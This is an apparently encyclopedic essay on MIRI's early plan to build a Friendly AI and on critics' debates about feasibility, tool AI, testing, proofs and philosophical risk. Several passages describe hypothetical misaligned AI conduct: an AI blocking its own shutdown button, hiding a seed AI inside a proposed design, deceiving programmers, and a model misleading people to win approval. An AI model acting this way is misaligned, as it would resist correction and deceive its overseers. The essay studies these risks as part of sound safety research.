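# Whether Friendly AI Can Be Built, and Whether Studying the Question Raises the Risk

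## The plan to build a Friendly AI

A Friendly AI is a superhuman artificial intelligence whose goals reliably serve human interests, and keep serving them after the system has rewritten its own code. An Unfriendly AI is a superhuman AI whose goals do not serve human interests. It might be hostile, but the people who worried about it mostly had indifference in mind. Both terms come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. From about 2003 the Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, held that somebody had to design a Friendly AI before anybody built an Unfriendly one, and that the Institute itself might have to do it. Critics thought the attempt would probably fail and would make a disaster more likely. That dispute led to a narrower one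 about whether it is safe even to study the design to find out if a Friendly AI can be built.

### Why the first design seemed decisive

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses "Friendly" to describe the outward behaviour of any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. Such an AI is Friendly if its actions benefit people and do not harm them. The term implies nothing about how the AI works internally, and does not mean that it has a copy of the human instinct for friendship. When people asked what a Friendly AI would bring about, Yudkowsky's short answer included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He added that this summary would make sense to fellow humans but not to a young AI, and the design problem starts roughly with that difference in understanding.

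Yudkowsky also ruled out designs that depended on the AI staying at limited intelligence or believing false information, and he cautiously assumed that nobody could restrain it by force. His reason was the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in an AI's ability as it improves its own design. An AI that can do AI research can make a better version of itself, which can then do the same research better, and so on. Extra hardware would speed this up, and so would transistors, which switch far faster than neurons. He said AIs could pass far beyond the human level, and do so quickly on a human timescale.

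If an intelligence explosion happens fast enough, the first AI to go through one will outrun every rival project before a second AI is ready. The goals it has at that point will then shape everything afterwards. It has no reason to adopt different goals, since doing so would make its current goals harder to achieve. Its makers also cannot learn by trial and error. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, wrote in *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), a series of posts on strategy, that nobody can run several intelligence explosions and keep the one that went best.

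Some people who took the danger seriously were less sure of the sequence. In the discussion under that series, a contributor familiar with the thinking at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, recalled its estimates for the separate steps (AI this century, an explosion if there is AI, doom if there is an explosion). Each was between 20% and 80%, and he thought they multiplied out to between 10% and 20%. He was working from memory and could not find the figures. That total is far below the near-certainty he ascribed to the Singularity Institute, and the case for a crash effort on design weakens as the probability falls.

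The argument that indifference would be deadly has two premises, which the economist Bryan Caplan quoted in Yudkowsky's words. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that high intelligence can serve any compact goal, so AIs are not automatically nice. The second, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals call for many of the same means. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It doesn't hate anyone, but people are made of atoms it could turn into paperclips, so leaving them alive would mean making fewer. Caplan, replying as a sceptic, agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but found the rest of the first premise too full of jargon to judge.

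Builders' good intentions do not remove the problem. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined an AI trained to make humans smile that ends up with a goal best satisfied by covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces. Another AI, rewarded when users press a button to show that it has pleased them, fills the same space with ever larger representations of its reward total. These are thought experiments, and no one had observed a system doing this. Yudkowsky feared that builders would choose a goal that looks fine while the AI is weak, because a weak AI can satisfy it only in the ways they had in mind.

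### From speeding up AI to designing its goals

The *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes a founding aim that was nearly the opposite of this plan. MIRI wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality. If so, there would be no need to design an AI to be friendly, because any superintelligence would work out the right thing to do and then do it. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong once he looked into the problem, and MIRI changed course around 2003.

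Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the Institute's founding to 27 July 2000 and gives the purpose on its tax forms for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". A 2001 notice from Yudkowsky, which the nanotechnology think tank Foresight ran as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, also lists Friendly AI among the Institute's subjects. But it gives the Institute's long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching the "seed AI", a self-improving program that would become the first AI beyond human level. The Institute therefore seems to have used the word "Friendly" well before it changed its plan.

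Yudkowsky gives the same account. According to a summary of his 2008 post *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he first took up Friendly AI as a contingency plan, which let him reconsider his views on morality slowly, with a line of retreat open. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) describes how, in late 2002, he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. He concluded that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready".

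His reasons for taking so long matter for the later argument about teams. Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with the full breadth of human ability) gave credit to people who had code, or who were ready to write some as soon as they had funding. Anyone who said "I'm not ready to write code" lost a lot of status, and he had absorbed the same attitude himself. He may also have been reluctant to lose momentum. He thought the deeper cause was a feeling that the future could not really be lost. He had built careful arguments for going ahead at full speed, and he now saw that following even the best available argument could be fatal. Even the most careful project in the field might not be careful enough. Given how little he knew then, he could only have been saved by refusing to proceed until he positively knew it was safe.

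All of this comes from one man's account of himself, six years later. Because the account is unflattering, it is decent evidence of how an intelligent person can hold on to a dangerous plan. It is much weaker evidence of how good his judgment was after 2002.

The Institute now planned to work out the theory before building the machine. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the discussion of the same post. He thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a project that solved Friendliness first would probably not be the first to build one. He also expected anyone working without a concrete AGI design to miss important things. Another reader replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome. Neither point was obviously wrong, and the Institute had to take both into account.

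### What the theory had to contain

Yudkowsky divided the work of Friendly AI into three problems. The builders must keep a well-specified goal fixed while the AI rewrites itself. They must choose something good for the AI to do. And they must specify that goal in a way that does not wipe out the human species by default. He thought the third problem was by far the hardest and the first was relatively straightforward in theory.

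Keeping the goal fixed requires a theory of self-modifying agents. Before such an AI switches to a new version of itself, it needs grounds for confidence that the new version will pursue the same goal. Ordinary engineering confidence is not enough, because small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the goal, the chance that the original goal survives a thousand rewrites is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. This is why there is interest in something close to mathematical proof, and why Yudkowsky dislikes methods such as directed evolution, which change a system by chance and selection and hold no target constant.

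A related gap lies in decision theory, the formal study of which choice an agent should make given its beliefs and preferences. The textbook agent picks among actions while its own workings stay fixed. An AI that edits its source code is also choosing how it will make later decisions, and it has to reason about a system at least as complicated as itself. Edge's profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* identifies his main concern as a "reflective" decision theory, one able to describe agents that rewrite themselves completely and still keep stable preferences.

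He proposed that the AI's goal be coherent extrapolated volition, which is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act where those extrapolated wishes strongly agree and leave options open where they do not.

Yudkowsky's example for a single person is Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but fail to help him. For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to require much more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, a young AI was to leave the question pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or carry out a controlled shutdown, rather than guess.

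The indirectness was also meant to keep the builders from directly impressing their personal values on the AI, as Yudkowsky explained in *What I Think, If Not Why*. One reader of Muehlhauser's series called it a bold prediction that human wishes would converge, given how far small initial differences can spread. Yudkowsky thought people argued about this part of the plan too much because it was the easiest to argue about. Without a technical solution, he wrote, what the designer wants makes no difference to the outcome.

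Time was also limited. Destroying the world requires only a working self-improving system, which a blind search might find with enough computing power. He thought more computing power did not help at all with Friendliness, so each year of faster chips helped only careless developers.

### The team and the people around it

By 2012 the Institute had decided what kind of people should do the work, but did not yet have them. In *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012), Muehlhauser called working toward such a team a key part of the Institute's strategy. He wanted mathematicians at about the level of medallists in the International Mathematical Olympiad, since the work would require a great deal of new mathematics. They had to be trustworthy, because most of the work would concern AI architectures and could be dangerous in the hands of people less concerned with safety. They also had to be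 altruistic, determined, unusually rational, and so committed that no hedge fund or technology company could hire them away with what they knew. He admitted that the number of people on Earth who qualified might be very close to zero. The Institute therefore planned to find people with the mathematical ability, train them in rationality and AI risk, and give the best a three-month trial.

He did not think it obvious that the Institute should host the team in the end. He argued that a stronger organisation and a supply of such people would reduce the risk from AI whatever the final strategy. That spring, his strategy series still listed "How hard is it to create Friendly AI?" as an open question.

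The research effort was tiny. A reply in the LessWrong thread *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?* attributed most of the technical work to Yudkowsky and a smaller part to Marcello Herreshoff. LessWrong, where most of this dispute took place, is a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing on human reasoning. He had spent several years mainly on that writing, partly to recruit, and was reluctant to release results he thought relevant to building AGI.

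Several other people appear repeatedly in the dispute. Carl Shulman worked for the Institute for years, mostly on strategy. Paul Christiano, an Olympiad silver medallist, was a research associate in 2012. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser reported that Christiano was developing a "probabilistic metamathematics", begun at a workshop in November 2012, which tried to let a formal system assign probabilities to statements about itself. Vladimir Nesov regularly contributed to LessWrong on decision theory and Friendly AI. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, also wrote there but was not on the Institute's staff. He was still criticising the plan in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* in 2025, long after MIRI had dropped it.

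The best-known critic was Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who published a long critique of the Institute in May 2012. His first objection was that any AGI set to maximise a supposedly Friendly goal would be extraordinarily dangerous, even if the Institute had succeeded in everything else. A LessWrong user reposted this objection for debate as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*.

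A common answer to such criticism was that it was too early to decide, and that a serious investigation of feasibility and safety should come first. Wei Dai responded to that answer the same month in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012). He thought it made sense, but that the investigation would itself be risky if the team were overconfident, swayed by the effort it had already spent, attached to its role, or prone to splitting up and spreading what it had learned. He asked how rational such a team was likely to be, and whether that was enough for the benefits to outweigh the risks.

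## Whether a small team could build it and know it was safe

People who asked whether Friendly AI was feasible meant different things. Some wanted to know whether it is possible in principle, that is, whether any program with the right properties exists. Others doubted that the Institute could finish before a rival built something unsafe. Still others worried about verification, because the builders would have to know the machine was safe before switching it on, with far more confidence than people usually have in new software. A design that is possible in principle could still come too late, or its builders could be unable to tell whether it was safe.

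### Whether it is possible at all

Almost nobody in the dispute claimed that a Friendly AI was impossible. In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three sceptics to argue about strategy: Karnofsky, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Yudkowsky said he thought there were very few things people could not do in 200 years. His example was a superintelligence that does not believe there is a number between 16 and 18.

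Muehlhauser had been more guarded in 2012. He noted that the human brain proves general intelligence can exist, but that nothing yet proved an agent could keep shaping the world by one stable set of preferences. He allowed that the idea might be incoherent.

One obstacle in principle could be stated precisely. Suppose an AI acts only after proving that the action serves its goal, and it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check in advance every proof the successor will find, so it needs a general reason to believe that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P" for a statement P only when it can already prove P. The AI therefore cannot trust everything that a successor with the same rules of proof proves.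 It can trust one that uses weaker rules, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

Yudkowsky called this the Löbian obstacle, and in 2013 he had some trouble explaining that he did not think it was a big obstacle to AI. Steinhardt had heard him say so several times and assumed he meant a small obstacle that still stood in the way. Yudkowsky thought a successful theory might never run into the problem. He valued it because it was defined clearly enough for other people to work on. He found Christiano's probabilistic metamathematics an especially promising way around it, one which suggested that the difficulty comes from demanding infinite precision.

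So even a complete solution to the puzzle would have shown little about the project as a whole. Yudkowsky guessed that specifying the goal would be about 10% of the work, and that the other 90% would be building the rest of the AI so that the goal kept working as the AI improved itself.

### Whether the Institute could finish first

In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala described the Institute's programme as developing the perfect theory and then implementing it as a safe, working AGI before anyone else built one. They agreed that the Institute led on theory, since almost nobody else was working on it, but they saw no reason to expect it to lead in implementation. The AGI designs of the time, such as OpenCog, were big, messy systems full of rules of thumb. They argued that a team willing to use whatever worked would beat a team that first had to satisfy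 a theory. Legg had made much the same objection in 2008.

People at the Institute answered that if nobody can add safety to a finished AI, research on Friendliness has to settle basic questions of design, and the results would help with building any AGI. Whoever had the theory would therefore have a head start. Fox and Sotala doubted this, because the theory would describe an ideal reasoner and any working program would have to differ greatly from it. They pointed to AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect agent. Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber and their colleagues were trying to scale it down into something practical, but had so far produced only toy systems.

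By their rough calculation, a team with a 10% chance of achieving complete safety has a 10% chance of a safe outcome. A stopgap that would provide only 40% safety, but that a team has a 40% chance of getting to work, gives a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4). People could also pursue both at once. At a minimum, Sotala and Fox wanted the Institute to share what it learned with the people who were building imperfect AIs anyway.

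Yudkowsky complained of "lots of strawmanning" and said the 40% was imaginary. He said he had seen many people propose safety measures that they thought had a 40% chance of working and that he knew had none. He again argued that small risks compound, this time over a billion rewrites, so the design must not carry a separate risk at each one. He said he was not seeking perfect safety, only a probability of failure below 1, and had not found an easier way to get it. He added that someone content with 40% would never study the problem closely enough to discover that the real figure was zero.

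That reply is convincing if the AI will rewrite itself a billion times with nobody able to step in. Fox and Sotala had already granted that the pure theory would be worth pursuing, even with a low chance of success, if a fast intelligence explosion was sure to follow the first AGI, but they did not think anyone knew that it would. They also suggested treating an intuitive 99% as about 70%. If that leaves a 30% chance that stopgaps are not hopeless, their 16% falls to about 5%, which is still worth having alongside the theory.

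A bigger effort might have been faster. Karnofsky argued in 2013 that the problem was far too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself, and needed to become an academic field on the scale of string theory. Yudkowsky said he would like that plan much better if he could see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without anyone having known how to build an AGI five years earlier. Most of the work was building AI to an unusually rigorous standard, so publishing it would also help careless builders. Karnofsky replied that people had sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology until they were ready, often with governments taking control of it.

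Wei Dai thought the order of the work made things worse for a small team. He believed a team would have to get most of the way to an AGI before it could start on many of the problems specific to Friendliness, and that those problems would then take a long time to solve, so a rival who skipped them would finish sooner.

Muehlhauser called it "quite a reasonable objection" to ask how a team at a nonprofit could build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI. Yudkowsky replied that he did not really think in those terms, and that he saw the problem and tried to pull resources toward it. That is an honest account of his attitude, but it does not answer the objection.

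The critics were right about speed. Large companies built the most capable AI systems of 2026 by training neural networks with enormous amounts of data and computing power, before anyone had a theory of Friendliness. But the sudden explosion that would have made second place worthless has not happened. So far, developers have released one model after another and been able to test each one and correct some of its faults in the next. This is closer to the slow course that Fox and Sotala wanted to prepare for.

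### Tools in place of agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to a user who is free to ignore it. Tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in almost any software. He also thought a superhuman tool would help so much with designing a safe agent that nobody would need to work out a theory of Friendliness beforehand.

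In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky went through the parts that this sketch leaves unspecified. The program has to work out what the user wants, predict consequences, search among more plans than it could ever list, and explain its choice. To find better plans than humanity can, it would have to do original research and write its own code. Computer scientists needed decades of mathematics and programming to produce a program that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, and they could not have done it by copying ordinary human planning.

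Explaining the plan is also hard. The chess computer Deep Blue can show its user which pawn to move, but the full reason for the move is a search through billions of possible sequences. The designers might therefore require plans that people can understand, but they would still have to decide exactly what the program scores. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program predicts, with great confidence, that he will die soon whatever he does, and he kills himself, which ends the disease at no cost. If the designers score only how good the result is, the program may give people false information that leads them to that result.

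Yudkowsky concluded that a safe tool would need the same kind of specialists as a safe agent. He also doubted that tools were the natural form of software. A car changes its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because consulting a human is slow and often adds nothing. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could still build an agent.

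These replies show that "it only makes suggestions" is not a specification, but they don't show that a tool would be as dangerous as an agent. When Amodei and Steinhardt pressed Yudkowsky on this in 2013, his position turned out to be less absolute. He thought a question-answering machine with no goals at all might be safe, but that it would take about 50 years longer to develop than a Friendly AI, because a machine without goals could not help design itself. Amodei said it was new to him that the objection was about difficulty.

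Karnofsky's picture was accurate to the extent that developers built systems that mainly answered questions, and put them to wide use, before they had capable agents. They then turned the same models into agents as soon as they could, as Muehlhauser would have expected. Karnofsky had addressed that possibility too, writing that a programmer who releases an agent to get ahead of rivals is already ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to slow down to use a theory of Friendliness.

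Karnofsky's other doubt about usefulness concerned the Institute's scenario, which depended on a sudden jump from narrow programs to general intelligence. He put the chance that "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" would end up as irrelevant or meaningless categories above 90%. The same worry came up in a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), in which Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Institute, called for research on tripwires, mechanisms hidden from an AGI that automatically shut it down if it behaves unexpectedly. Tallinn conceded that nobody could say how valuable such tools were without knowing how long it would be before they were used. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly the issue, and that some of the Institute's work reminded him of "trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use".

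Muehlhauser replied that the team's job was to become expert in which lines of research would stay relevant, rather than to bet on one design. That is a reasonable job description, but it makes the team's success very hard for an outsider to measure, which was another of Karnofsky's complaints.

### Whether safety has to go in first

Karnofsky wanted people to tackle the philosophical problems later, in a laboratory where they could experiment on a real AI. Much of the conversation in the Open Philanthropy transcript is about whether that would be too late. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of going to an AGI project 30 years later with results that would make its machine safe. He thought the project would need to have worked with far more concern than was normal in AI from the start. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, for which engineers choose a different architecture because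 they need guarantees about its behaviour.

Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in development they could add it. Building it in from the start would take the least technical work but would require persuading many more builders. Amodei asked about an image recognition program of the kind Google might sell within 10 or 20 years. Even if nobody had built it with safety in mind or could say exactly what it was doing inside, he did not see why an AI that used it would have to be dangerous.

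Yudkowsky was less strict about the parts of an AI that form beliefs than about the parts that choose actions. If one part searches for proofs and another checks them, the search can work in any way, as long as it cannot break out and take over the rest of the system. He would be "basically happy" to put the image program in a Friendly AI if it used a well-understood learning algorithm. He wanted rigour in whatever decides on actions, and above all in whatever decides on changes to the AI's own code, because a mistake there can permanently alter what the AI is trying to do. He thought nobody could take a finished conglomerate and add a Friendly architecture on top.

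Both sides could therefore accept opaque components. But Yudkowsky's line between beliefs and actions is hard to draw in the systems people went on to build. In a large language model, the same trained network predicts, plans and picks the next step, which is probably one of the worse cases by the standard he set in 2013.

Amodei and Steinhardt also suspected that bad goals and bad understanding would go together. In Yudkowsky's old example, an AI that seeks smiles turns to making smiley faces once it is powerful enough. Steinhardt called this AI "extraordinarily dysfunctional", and Amodei said it had a brittle model of the world. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference between a smile and happiness. He said it had pursued the same goal before and after it became powerful, and that the programmers had misunderstood.

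Yudkowsky treated goals and beliefs differently because with beliefs "reality bites back". An AI that comes to think things fall upward will make failed predictions, which its healthy parts can detect. But if something alters 10% of its goals, the other 90% give it no way to detect that the change was a mistake. Amodei still expected many potentially dangerous AIs to fail early, since an AI has to work to be safe. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but said an AI could work without being safe.

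Steinhardt answered that an AI good at predicting people would have to learn what they really want, if only as one concept among a thousand, and that the task would be to connect that concept to the AI's actions. Yudkowsky thought the AI would instead naturally form a concept of whatever gets humans to agree, which includes every way of fooling them. Neither could settle this by argument. Steinhardt accepted that specifying goals was a real problem, and he expected commercial pressure to produce work on it. He mentioned programs that watch an expert drive and infer what the expert is trying to achieve. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on the general problem, Steinhardt did not know of anyone, and Yudkowsky predicted that the same would be true in 30 years.

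That prediction failed early. AI companies now routinely train their models on human judgments of their answers, and they employ researchers to improve the method. But a model that learns from approval can learn to win it by misleading people, which was Yudkowsky's original worry about the concept.

### What testing can establish

Yudkowsky said he trusted statistical guarantees within their stated conditions, though Steinhardt had the impression that he distrusted them altogether. If 1,000 independent trials under the same conditions all succeed, he would accept that the next one has less than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing.

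If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n, so a team that sees no failures in 1,000 trials can rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 0.3%. Yudkowsky's figure for a proper Friendly AI was 99.99999%, which permits one failure in ten million. A team would need about 30 million trials without a failure to support that figure by testing alone.

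He objected mainly to the assumption that the conditions stay the same. When a system that has worked 10,000 times in simulation first runs in the real world, it runs under different conditions. An AI that becomes superintelligent will have options it never had during the tests, and each change to its own code may be a critical failure. He doubted that testing could get anyone even to 90% confidence. He said that a team with a well-founded 90% should be able to reach 99.99999% with a little more effort, so a stated 90% would make him suspect the calculation.

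Steinhardt replied that conditions change for every working system. He argued that an AI that cannot cope with change will fail long before it is superintelligent, so builders will have to solve the problem anyway. Yudkowsky agreed that the two problems were similar at a fundamental level, and said this was the only reason for hope, but he expected many more things to change at once. This seems to be their real disagreement, and no experiment available in 2013 could have settled it.

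None of the participants proposed relying on proofs alone. Muehlhauser said that engineers preparing a Mars probe test some parts statistically, prove certain properties of others, and add spare hardware in case cosmic rays damage the first set. Steinhardt disliked the comparison because space is such a simple environment. Amodei thought that when a system is too complex to predict, people can either try harder for formal guarantees or give up on them and think more statistically.

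Yudkowsky wanted the formal part to cover the AI's reasoning, not the outside world. A team might prove that the AI revises its beliefs by something close to Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, and that the approximation does not add a separate chance of error at every self-modification. He said they "probably can't do that either" in full, but might manage a weaker version. The theorems would then be about a computer program, which people can prove things about.

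Amodei thought that what mattered most was transparency, or how well people can see what an AI is doing and why. He argued that if the AI prints out its predictions, people can reject any plan that would have terrible results. Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI for a design that would cure malaria and getting one that also contains the seed of a small AI, labelled as the "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Even if the AI were hiding nothing, its explanation might be too long for anyone to follow.

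Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier. He was not hopeful, since AI researchers looked first for methods that worked and only afterwards tried to interpret them. He was badly wrong to say that neural networks had lost, and Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". But neural networks then took over the field, which gave Yudkowsky more reason to worry about transparency, because researchers can now read some of what happens inside a large network but far from all of it.

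### The argument from the history of philosophy

Carl Shulman expected that a well-chosen team would adopt very high standards of proof, and would drop any design that it could not show to be safe. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* (2013), Wei Dai asked how any team could reach such a standard. He argued from the outside view, which means judging a project by how similar projects have fared. Spelled out, his argument has four steps:

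1. A Friendly AI design makes many philosophical assumptions, some of them without stating them.
2. Once the AI is in charge, many of those assumptions become permanent.
3. In the whole history of philosophy, people have fully solved virtually no significant problem.
4. A team that believes it has complete and correct answers to a range of such problems is therefore very likely to be wrong somewhere, however good its reasons look from the inside.

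He then asked why the team should aim for proof if everyone could foresee that it would not get it. He also quoted Yudkowsky's own rule that the outside view works better than the inside view for problems that resemble one another and in which optimism and unforeseen trouble are common.

If a design depends on ten separate philosophical answers, and the team has a 90% chance of being right about each, the chance that all ten are right is about 35% (0.9^10). How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Muehlhauser thought some mistakes would make the future worthless, such as giving an AI a perfect account of human values except for consciousness. If most errors are milder, a design can survive several.

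The claim about permanence is open to challenge. Yudkowsky's proposed goal, coherent extrapolated volition, was supposed to settle most moral questions by extrapolating what people would wish if they knew more. The builders would have fewer answers to fix in advance, but they would still have to decide what counts as knowing more and whose wishes to extrapolate.

One reader objected that philosophy looks so unsuccessful only because people stop calling a problem philosophical once they have solved it. The philosopher David Chalmers replied to this in the discussion of *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*. A 2009 survey had asked about 1,000 professional philosophers thirty important questions, and on the major ones they typically split between 50–50 and 70–30. Chalmers admitted that today's big questions are bound to be unsettled. He suggested that a fair test would take the big questions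 of 1611 or 1711 and see how many have agreed answers now, in philosophy and in other fields. He predicted that philosophy would do much worse, but nobody had run that test.

Wei Dai gave a better answer, which was that the problems that left philosophy were generally ones where people could check a proposed solution, by experiment or by going through a proof. He saw no sign that solutions to the problems in a Friendly AI design could be checked in these ways. If he was right, the successes of the sciences give little reason to expect that a Friendly AI team could solve those problems.

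Yudkowsky thought that hard philosophical problems are hard only because people are confused, and that the answers fit on a page or less once the confusion is gone. Wei Dai replied that an answer's length has nothing to do with how hard it is to find. Whether P equals NP, a famous question about what computers can solve efficiently, has a one-word answer but is extremely hard to settle. He added that the justification for an answer matters too. Mathematicians can prove their answers, but in philosophy he knew of no method except to keep looking for flaws in an idea and slowly become more confident when none are found.

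Yudkowsky also rejected the comparison with past philosophers, because he thought so differently from them that he could infer little about his own chances from their failures. He made an exception for Gary Drescher, who had independently reached the same solution to the problem of free will. Yudkowsky would be nervous if Drescher had spent decades failing to solve one of the problems in Friendly AI with the methods Yudkowsky intended to use.

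This was a risky exception for him to make. Wei Dai reported that when he and Drescher last discussed the approach to decision theory that Drescher and Yudkowsky both favoured, Drescher was not highly confident in it and was still looking for alternatives. Wei Dai had thought of some of the same ideas independently, and asked whether he belonged in the comparison as well, since he too had doubts. He also listed theories that had looked excellent to very able people until others found the problems, including Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from evidence. Even if a group may choose its own reference class, its most confident member should explain why he is more confident than the few others in it.

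Wei Dai was afraid that Yudkowsky would get the answers wrong while believing them right, not that he would fail and waste his donors' money. Dai recalled that Yudkowsky used to say he had solved metaethics, the question of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, but the solution had left Dai "totally dissatisfied". Whatever part ordinary human bias plays in such confidence, the outside-view argument holds even for a team with no special bias, provided that its members cannot check their answers.

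Christiano disputed the first step, that a good outcome requires someone to solve hard philosophical problems. Builders could aim for machines that pursue what people would have wanted after longer thought, or that leave their owners in control and able to choose again later. People face the question of what counts as good reflection whether or not they build AI. The remaining question is whether people, after thinking longer, would agree that the AI had followed their wishes, which is mostly empirical, though hard to test. He added that there are usually many ways to reach a goal, so it is unlikely that all of them require the same impossible step.

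Wei Dai thought that "remain in control" contained a hard problem, because an advanced AI will influence which options people see and what they choose, so somebody has to say which kinds of influence are acceptable. He also did not find empirical questions reassuring when they are hard to test, such as whether a program has security holes, which people are not good at finding. Christiano answered that people can often achieve something without being able to define it. He also complained that both Wei Dai and Yudkowsky were very sure the problem was hard, based on intuition and a few unrepresentative examples.

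Their disagreement then returned to timing. Wei Dai feared that even if careful people could stay in control of their AIs, others would not wait for them. Someone with short-term aims, or with values simple enough to write down easily, can deploy each new advance at once, and careful developers fall a little further behind each time. So Christiano's approach may avoid the philosophical problems and still be overtaken by less careful ones. In practice, developers have taken roughly his approach. They train, supervise and correct their models without having settled metaethics, and this has produced useful systems. But this experience does not yet show what happens when an AI is much better than its supervisors at judging its own work.

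### Proofs, and what they are proofs of

Karnofsky imagined that the Institute had a formal argument that its AI was Friendly and believed the argument to be airtight. A hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it, and the Institute then switched the AI on. He thought the chance of an outcome about as bad as an Unfriendly AI was still above 90%, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. The formula might fail to capture the values the programmers had in mind, or it might capture them correctly and the values might turn out to be catastrophic. Or the goal might be fine but the AI's model of the world flawed, in a way that shows only after it has changed a great deal. He wrote that complex plans usually fail when nobody can try them out and learn from the results.

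He illustrated his thinking by quoting Wei Dai on cryptography. A cryptographer who wants to prove a scheme secure first defines what an attacker can see and do, and what counts as breaking the scheme. The proof then shows that anyone who breaks it under those rules could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is very hard. The proof may contain a mistake, or it may be correct but rest on a wrong definition, for example one that ignores an attacker's ability to measure how long the device takes to respond. Wei Dai said that both kinds of mistake still happened after decades of research. He thought proving an AI Friendly would be harder, probably much harder, and that nobody would have decades to refine the methods.

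A research assistant in cryptography, commenting on the article by Fox and Sotala, had seen a theorem from a major peer-reviewed journal turn out to be false after a student tried to implement it for a thesis. People should therefore not take the tiny probability in a security theorem at face value. If the theorem puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a hundred that the theorem is false, nearly all the real risk comes from the possibility that it is false. Fox and Sotala had applied the same reasoning to any future proof of Friendliness.

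Another commenter proposed many layers of protection, so that a mistake in one would not be fatal. Yudkowsky accepted this as a fallback. For example, a team might install a check that stops the AI the moment it begins to look for ways to deceive its programmers. If the check went off, he thought the team should give up the whole approach, and that fixing the fault and carrying on would be suicidal. Such layers work best against dramatic failures. Someone asked how they would help with a subtle mistake in the AI's goals that threw away nine-tenths of the value of the future. An AI with that kind of mistake might never set off an alarm.

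In 2013 Yudkowsky could still say that human mathematicians did much larger and more interesting things than automatic theorem-provers. By the end of 2026 AI systems are proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and they can write proofs in a formal language that a program called a proof checker verifies line by line. Such a check would very probably catch a mistake like the one in the student's journal theorem. A small team also depends less on finding a few brilliant mathematicians than the Institute did in 2012.

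Machine checking doesn't correct a wrong definition, though, and an exchange from the 2013 conversation shows how easily people can prove the wrong thing. Yudkowsky asked for an AI that lets people shut it down and that keeps this property while it rewrites itself. Steinhardt suggested modelling it as a program that reads a zero or a one every thousand steps and must stop if it reads a one. Programmers can prove that a program does this with standard methods, but Yudkowsky said it missed the point. An AI that wants to stack red blocks as high as possible will build a lower stack if it stops, so it has a reason to put its hand in front of the shutdown button. Steinhardt then proposed an AI that pursues its goal as well as it can while always obeying the signal to stop. He agreed that it would still block the button, because it could obey every signal while making sure that none came.

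A better theorem would have to rule out interference with the people who might press the button, so it would need definitions of interference and manipulation. Yudkowsky doubted that manipulation has any simple boundary that a designer could write down. The theorem would also need a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings, including those people, and the proof would not cover situations that the description left out.

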